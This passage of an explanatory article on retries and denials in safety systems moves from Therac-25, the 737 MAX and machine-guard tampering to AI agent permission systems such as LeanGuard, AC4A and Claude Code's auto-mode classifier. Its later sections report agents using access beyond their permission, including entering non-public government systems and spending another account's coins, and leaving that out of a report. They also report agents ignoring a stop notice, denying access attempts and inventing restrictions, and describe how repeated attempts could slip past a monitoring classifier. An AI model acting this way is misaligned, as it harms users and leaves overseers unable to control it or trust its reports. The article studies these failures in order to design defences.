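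Neither the comparison nor the retry limit would be enough alone. With only the retry limit, a single faulty sensor could still cause one false activation, and if its reading swung between high and low, each new high reading could cause another. With only the comparison, MCAS could act repeatedly if two sensors were wrong in the same way and still agreed. The limit on the stabiliser's movement protects the pilots in both cases because it does not depend on detecting the error.

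As with the Therac-25, one early remedy relied on the machine's operators. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure as an interim measure. The second crash came four months later. In its review, the FAA therefore required that safety after a foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

Repetition was only one of seven safety issues the FAA identified. Indonesian investigators found that a repair had left the Lion Air aircraft's replacement sensor miscalibrated, and that nobody had detected the error. A warning that the two sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft with an optional display. The crews also had to cope with several other effects of the faulty sensor. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* also covers fragmented oversight and pilots who did not know about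 MCAS.

### What accident reports can't measure

The Therac-25 and 737 MAX accidents show how a badly designed retry can add to the harm, but not how often it does, because investigators study the cases that end in injury. A machine with an equally bad pause key may run for years without an overdose, and nobody writes a report about it. The Tyler centre treated more than 500 patients in two years before its first serious accident. By contrast, Curiosity's operators had a record of every drive, so they could calculate how often drives stopped.

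The repairs also can't show how much any one change helped, even if the accidents stopped afterward. AECL made more than 20 changes to the Therac-25, and Boeing changed software, procedures, training and maintenance. Leveson and Turner warn that attributing an accident to a single cause is usually a serious mistake. They also had to infer most of what they wrote about AECL's software development from letters and other documents.

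### Nuisance stops and defeated safeguards

An abort condition can also cause harm by triggering too often. Suppose one push in 1,000 is dangerous and the force limit catches all of these, but one harmless push in 10 also triggers a stop. In 1,000 pushes, the arm stops about 101 times, and only one of those stops is necessary. A technician who inspects the socket after each stop will find nothing wrong about 99% of the time and may quit checking, just as people may approve a software agent's permission prompts without reading them. If only one harmless push in 1,000 triggered a stop, about half the stops would be necessary.

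People may also disable the safeguard. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues studied this for the German accident insurers, mainly in metalworking, in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006). In a general questionnaire, 940 people, about 65% of them safety inspectors or specialists, estimated that nearly 37% of protective devices were temporarily or permanently defeated. Safety specialists employed by companies estimated just under a third.

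The second questionnaire covered 202 machines on which inspectors had found a defeated safeguard or workers had pointed one out. Defeating a safeguard took about 12 minutes on average. When workers defeated one for a particular task, such as setting up the machine, they usually left it defeated during automatic operation too. These machines had 27 accidents and 13 near misses, but not all of the accidents were due to the tampering, and the study had no comparison group of machines with working safeguards.

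Operators rated the danger lower than inspectors did, at an average of 2.53 compared with 4.23 on a scale from 1 to 6. Apfeld and colleagues explain that people who repeatedly break a safety rule without being hurt come to see breaking it as harmless. The Therac-25 operators' experience fits this explanation, but the survey cannot show whether the rule-breaking or the low rating of danger came first. Operators who already thought a machine was harmless may have been more willing to defeat its safeguards.

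For a newer survey, *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, DGUV questioned 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them safety professionals. They estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on the rest. This does not show an improvement since 2006, because the earlier figure counted devices rather than machines and came from a different group of people. DGUV also recruited respondents through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, which may have attracted people especially interested in the problem.

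Troubleshooting and clearing faults were the tasks that most often led people to defeat safeguards, according to 63.3% of respondents. Some 45.4% said people frequently defeated movable guards, such as doors that stop the machine when opened. Fewer respondents, 14.9%, said the same of devices such as light barriers, which DGUV says workers generally find less of a hindrance.

Managers' behaviour also appears to matter. Where managers tolerated tampering, respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. The accident rates were 36.8% and 17.9% respectively. Tolerance may have led to more accidents, but it was also more common in small companies, so size or other differences between the companies may explain the gap.

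These surveys support the claim that people bypass safeguards that get in their way, but they don't separate false alarms from other kinds of obstruction. For example, a worker who needs to watch the cutting tool may disable a door switch that correctly stops the machine whenever someone opens the door.

A designer choosing a limit should consider how often workers will disable it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict force limit catches 99% of dangerous pushes when active, but workers disable it 27% of the time. It then catches only about 72% overall. A looser limit that catches 95% when active and is disabled 2% of the time catches about 93% overall, so it gives better protection.

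A better solution is to remove the reason for the bypass. Apfeld and colleagues found no safe way to do the job with the safeguard in place on about 30 to 40% of the machines where workers had defeated safeguards for automatic operation or setting up. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) likewise attributes much of the problem to machines without safe ways to set up, adjust and troubleshoot them. The arm could have a half-speed mode for clearing faults. A slower push allows a higher force limit, so a technician could free a stuck connector with fewer nuisance stops and the force sensor still connected.

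## Language-model agents: errors, denials and orders to stop

The arm's controller records a missed push and an excessive force separately, so it can't confuse them. A language-model agent usually has to infer such differences from text. It acts by writing a *tool call*, a structured request that names a program and its inputs. Other software runs the program and adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing its next step. Labels usually show whether a passage came from the user or from a tool, but a network error and a refusal can both come back as tool results, and an order to stop may be one line among thousands.

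These invented messages each call for a different response:

| Message | What it means | What would justify another try |
|---|---|---|
| "Connection timed out." | The outcome is unknown. | Proof that the first request had no effect, or an idempotency key |
| "Invalid date format." | The request failed for a known reason. | A corrected date |
| "Denied. Publishing needs the owner's approval." | A permission check refused the action. | The owner's approval |
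| "Stop working on the release." | A person has ended the work. | A later message from that person |

The third message is a *denial*, which is closest to a false precondition. The action never starts, so a denial is neither a failure nor an abort. Sending the same call again is pointless until something changes, though the agent may be able to bring about the change itself, for example by asking the owner.

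### Explaining a denial

Many denials don't tell the agent what would have to change. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested whether agents respond better when they do. Their system, LeanGuard, checks every tool call before it runs. Its rules are programs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. The test for letting a call through is

call allowed = at least one permission applies AND every requirement is met AND no prohibition applies AND every check ran without error

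Because of the last condition, LeanGuard denies a call when data is missing, just as the arm stops when the force sensor's signal is lost. LeanGuard also records each approved call before it runs. If the call's outcome is unknown, LeanGuard prevents the agent from repeating an operation that may happen only once.

The experiment used simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Five of Alibaba's Qwen models each attempted 278 tasks in each of two conditions. In one, when a call was denied, the models learned only that the call had not run. In the other, they also learned which rule it broke and got a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

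| | Bare denial | Denial with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Blocked calls** | 983 | 719 |
| **Different actions denied** | 620 | 526 |
| **Blocked calls per denied action** | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| **Denied actions later carried out with the requirement met** | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| **Tasks completed** | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Explanations cut repeated blocked calls for the same action from 363 to 193. The rise in recovered actions is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), but the rise in completed tasks could be (p = 0.13). With no checks, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks and made at least 33 forbidden changes. Bare denials lowered the completion rate by a statistically significant 3.8 percentage points, while denials with explanations lowered it by 1.8 points, which was not significant.

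A recovery rate of 9.1% looks poor, but many of the denied actions should never have gone ahead. Sankar and colleagues sort the denials into five kinds, and only some of them leave room for another try:

| Reason for the denial | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| **Invalid request** | The agent calls a tool that belongs to the customer's phone. | Use one of its own tools. |
| **Wrong state** | It tries to cancel a flight that has already departed. | Look for another way to help. |
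| **Missing earlier step** | It cancels a flight before looking up the details. | Look them up, then try again. |
| **No authority** | It changes an order that the customer has not confirmed changing. | Ask the customer. |
| **Prohibition** | It tries to cancel a non-refundable ticket. | Tell the customer that it can't. |

Missing authority was the most common reason for blocking a call, accounting for 572 of the 1,702 blocked calls. Another 313 were prohibited outright. An agent that receives only the word "denied" can't tell whether to correct the call or abandon it.

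The effect varied between models. The smallest recovered from five denials in each condition. With explanations, the largest recovered from 10 denials instead of 3, but it completed fewer tasks (71.2% against 75.9%). The explanations can't account for most of that drop, because the model met no denials in the explanation condition on 35 of the 43 tasks it solved only with bare denials. Each model tried each task once per condition, so some differences of this size are expected by chance. The customers were simulated and the models all came from one family, which limits how far the results apply.

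An explanation has a drawback too, because it shows where a limit lies to an agent that is trying to get around it.

LeanGuard can also search for a correction by itself. Of 252 denials caused by a wrong value in the request, it found a permitted alternative for 88, usually in about 2 milliseconds. Most of these corrections changed the refund's destination to the customer's original payment method. Sankar and colleagues ran the search afterwards, so the agents never saw the corrections. A corrected call would still have to pass the ordinary check, since the order's state might have changed in the meantime.

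Strict rules have the same drawback as a low force limit on the arm. In a second set of tests, attackers gave the agents malicious instructions, and LeanGuard allowed the agents to read data but not to change it. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%. But the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks required changing data. The rate stayed at about 75% on the phone company's tasks, which rarely required changes.

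### Mistaking how long a block lasts

An agent can also understand a block correctly but fail to notice when it ends. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems as personal assistants in eight simulated worlds, each lasting 60 days. The assistants had to notice problems, such as a paid insurance premium that the insurer listed as unpaid, and resolve them before a deadline. Success rates ranged from 23.6% to 61.6%.

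In one run, Google's Gemini treated a temporary block as final. It found that a food business had an inspection and a pickup at overlapping times, and tried to ask about this on Day 10, when the contact was unavailable. By Day 15 the contact was available again and the deadline was still a week away, but Gemini never tried again.

The opposite error is to repeat a finished step. Across five of the systems, the simulation rejected 106 repeats of operations it had already accepted as complete. In one case, Gemini carried out an operation on Day 6, received confirmation on Day 7, and then tried to use the same authorisation three more times. Most cases with repeats still counted as successes, so success rates alone would not have shown the problem.

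A retry limit could stop the repeats, but it would not make the agent return to the abandoned question. To do so, the agent has to record what the block depends on and when to check again.

An agent's notes about a failure also have to be accurate. Qwen submitted a request for a rent review on Day 19 and received a rejection saying that its evidence did not match the procedure. It guessed that another record was missing, although nobody had asked for one, and saved a note to retry once that record arrived. On Day 24 it was still waiting. Zhang and colleagues classified 1,936 failures and found that unsupported restrictions of this kind were the main problem in 18.9%.

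They then tested whether correcting a false restriction would help. At six points in the simulations, they gave a Qwen model a note falsely saying that it was not allowed to contact anyone about a problem. The model was actually allowed to ask questions, but not to make commitments.

| Note given to the model | Permitted questions asked |
|---|---|
| The false ban | 5 of 60 |
| The false ban in other words | 8 of 60 |
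| A correction separating questions from commitments | 60 of 60 |

The model never attempted contact in the 360 comparison runs where it really was forbidden. The model could follow either rule, so the result depended on whether the note was accurate. The experiment tested only the next step, not whether the model went on to solve the problem.

Specific instructions also helped outside the planted cases. The five systems followed up in time in all 225 eligible cases where a reply specified which field to correct or indicated that part of a matter was still open, and 200 of these cases ended well.

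### Choosing who responds to a denial

The designer can also decide in advance what an agent should do after a denial. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, describe a permission system for agents that use web pages and other programs. A permission in AC4A covers one kind of action on one set of data, such as reading the calendar for July 2026. If an agent tries to do more, the system blocks the attempt and returns an error message. Standing instructions to the agent then set one of four modes:

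| Mode | After a denial | Who grants the missing permission |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask** | The agent asks the user for the permission. | The user |
| **Skip** | The agent suggests a way to avoid the blocked data, or asks how to proceed. | Nobody |
| **Infer** | A language model drafts the permission and the agent waits for approval. | The user |
| **YOLO** | A language model drafts and grants the permission while the agent keeps retrying. | The system itself |

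In YOLO ("you only live once") mode, the permission check still runs, but a denial works like a network error. The agent only has to retry until the call goes through, so it effectively authorizes itself. Sharma and Grossman write that the mode provides no security beyond a log of what happened, and recommend it only for experiments or where a later audit is enough.

Ask and Skip are the safest of the four, provided the user sets the permissions by hand. Infer still leaves the decision to the user but makes it easier to approve a draft without reading it. An attacker could also influence the draft by planting instructions in something the model reads.

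### Claude Code's limit on denials

Claude Code is Anthropic's program for writing and running software with its Claude models. In its *auto mode*, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions that might do damage. Reading files and editing them in the project's folder usually need no review. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to classify a dangerous action as harmless.

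According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a single denial does not end the session. The agent receives the denial as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to route around the block. One reason to let the agent continue is that some denials are mistaken. In a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If those errors were independent, a session with 200 harmless calls would have about a 55% chance of at least one false block, so ending the session at every denial would make long tasks impractical.

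According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code pauses auto mode after three denials in a row or twenty in one session, and it goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

Anthropic originally designed Claude Code to end an unattended run at the limit. By November 2026 it had changed this so that the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working. An overnight job therefore continues despite a series of false blocks, but reaching the limit no longer returns control to a person. Users who want a stricter rule can choose a mode that refuses every action needing approval unless they have approved it beforehand.

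### What counting denials catches and misses

If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls and its mistakes are unrelated, it would block three harmless calls in a row about once in 16 million sets of three. A run of denials therefore usually has a common cause, but the cause need not be a misbehaving agent. Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, such as which servers belong to the company. It may then keep blocking the agent from sending files to one of those servers. Three denials in a row indicate that another try won't help, but they don't show whether the agent or the classifier is at fault.

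A count also gives every denial the same weight, so a blocked attempt to delete a company's database adds as much as a blocked attempt to post a harmless comment. The count leaves out actions that the classifier wrongly approves.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that its user had not authorised. It missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If an agent made three different attempts at the same dangerous result, and each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

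1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

If the attempts were independent, an unattended agent that made ten of them would have about an 84% chance of getting at least one past the check. They probably wouldn't be independent, since a classifier that detects a danger once will often detect it again. But the calculation shows why a limit on denials can't make up for a check that misses too many dangerous actions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, asking Claude to clean up a proposed change does not give it permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

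Once the limit returns control to a person, safety depends on how carefully that person reads the prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because most prompts are for safe commands. In a controlled study that gives better evidence, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

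| | Testers blocked it | Testers approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked it** | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| **Auto mode allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 (11%) |
| **Total** | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding their review to the classifier's would have helped little. They also became less careful during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The Therac-25's operators had similarly grown used to harmless stops.

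Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had no code of their own to lose. The study also examined routine prompts, whereas a prompt that appears only after three denials is rarer and may get more attention. Anthropic's other figures give some support to that idea, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval but only 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. A prompt that listed all three blocked actions and the rule behind each would give the user more to judge than the third command alone.

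In Claude Code, a user can clear a *soft* denial by naming the exact action. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise Claude to overwrite the shared history, but an explicit request to do so on a particular branch does. A *hard* denial, which by default covers sending private data outside, stays in force whatever the user writes in the conversation. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Claude Code also marks calls that it blocked because the classifier gave no usable answer, so that the user doesn't think the classifier judged them dangerous.

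### Making an order to stop last

An order to stop given in conversation is harder to enforce than a denial, because it may not be part of any permission check. In November 2026 the security company Irregular reported a test in which the agent continued in most runs after receiving a notice to refrain.

If a user tells Claude Code "don't push", meaning that Claude must not send its changes to the shared project, a classifier blocks any attempt to do so. Only the user can lift such an order. If the user tells Claude to wait for a review, Claude can't lift the restriction by deciding that the review has happened.

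Claude Code keeps the order in the conversation, which the classifier rereads at each check. When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code replaces older parts with a summary, and the order can disappear. The arm's designer avoids this problem by storing the lockout where it will survive a power cut. Anthropic similarly recommends writing a permanent rule in the settings if the order must hold.

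An order can also fail because it reaches only one part of the system. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* describes two assistants made by xAI. A user declined one assistant's offers of recurring tasks four times in an afternoon, and it replied that it would stop offering. The next morning the same assistant tried to open the user's email, calendar and other accounts. Over five days the two assistants made 31 such access requests, some while their owners' laptops were switched off. When an employee asked one of them about the requests, it denied making any.

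The company's gateway required a person to approve each request within three minutes and blocked all 31, so the assistants never reached the data. This account comes from NewCore, the security company that makes the gateway and whose employees were using the assistants. NewCore says xAI attributed the requests to a background feature that checks connected accounts without waiting for a message. xAI has since let organisations turn the feature off, but it remains on by default.

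If that explanation is right, the conversation and the background feature were separate sources of attempts, and the user's refusal applied only to the conversation. The equivalent mistake with the robot arm would be to stop the current push while a scheduler kept ordering new ones. The gateway correctly rejected the requests one at a time, but that was not enough to end them. A limit of twenty denials, counted across both assistants and all five days, would have alerted someone before the 31st.

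### Retries that take more authority

Some of the most serious incidents began with ordinary failures. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reports that an OpenAI model had trouble finding public statistics for its research and then entered non-public parts of an Australian government service without permission. OpenAI disclosed this in September 2026 and said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials.

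Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes a similar case from June 2026, which OpenAI discovered three months later. A research model had to run a program on a test version of the Ethereum network, where the coins have no monetary value. It could not get any free test coins, so it spent some from someone else's account. In its reasoning, the model considered whether this was ethical and concluded that the coins were effectively abandoned. Its final report left out where they had come from. OpenAI concluded that the model had substituted its own judgement about harm for the account holder's permission.

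In both cases the first obstacle was a plain failure, so trying again was reasonable. The information was hard to find in one case, and the free coins were unavailable in the other. A controller that checked only for danger might also have allowed the next step, because spending worthless coins probably hurt nobody. That step was wrong because the agent's permission covered only the first attempt.

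This suggests a rule to add to the two tests: a retry may not use more authority than the first attempt had. Written as a check, it is

permissions the retry needs − permissions granted for the first attempt = nothing

For single calls, AC4A subtracts the permissions an agent has from those the call needs, and the call fails if any remain. For example, an agent with permission to read a calendar for January can't make a call that needs January and February, because February remains. To apply this rule to retries, the system would compare every later attempt with the permissions the user gave at the start. AC4A's YOLO mode breaks the rule because the list of granted permissions grows each time the agent retries.

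"Authority" here has to mean permission, not ability. The OpenAI model could spend the coins, but the account holder had not agreed to it. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and began looking for other credentials instead of asking. Those credentials might have worked, but they could have been issued for a different job.

The rule allows safer alternatives. After an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, where anyone could have read it. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. Claude could have retried the internal drive or saved the report in the project folder without new authority.

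A safer alternative is sometimes harder to tell from a workaround, and the difference depends on what the denial was meant to prevent. If it was meant to prevent a risky method, such as deleting files by a broad pattern that might match the wrong ones, the agent can delete a single file by its exact name. But if it was meant to prevent a result, such as private data leaving the company, any other way of reaching that result would also circumvent the denial.

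The rule also doesn't make a permitted retry safe. An agent that is allowed to delete a file can still delete the wrong one. An agent may also have a good reason to need more authority. It should then ask for it, and the approval should cover only what the person meant to allow.

Mint reports that in September 2026, Meta's assistant Muse accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the reviewer Matt Robb was selling, and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address. Robb had chosen "Always" when Muse asked for permission, but had expected it to check with him before accepting an offer. Meta said that its privacy controls had not been breached and that it would make the permission prompt clearer.

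Claude Code normally treats an approval as covering one action. LeanGuard is stricter, because it ties each confirmation to the exact details the customer saw and lets the agent use it only once. Under that rule, Robb's approval would have covered only one sale to one buyer at one price, and Muse would have had to ask again about any other offer.
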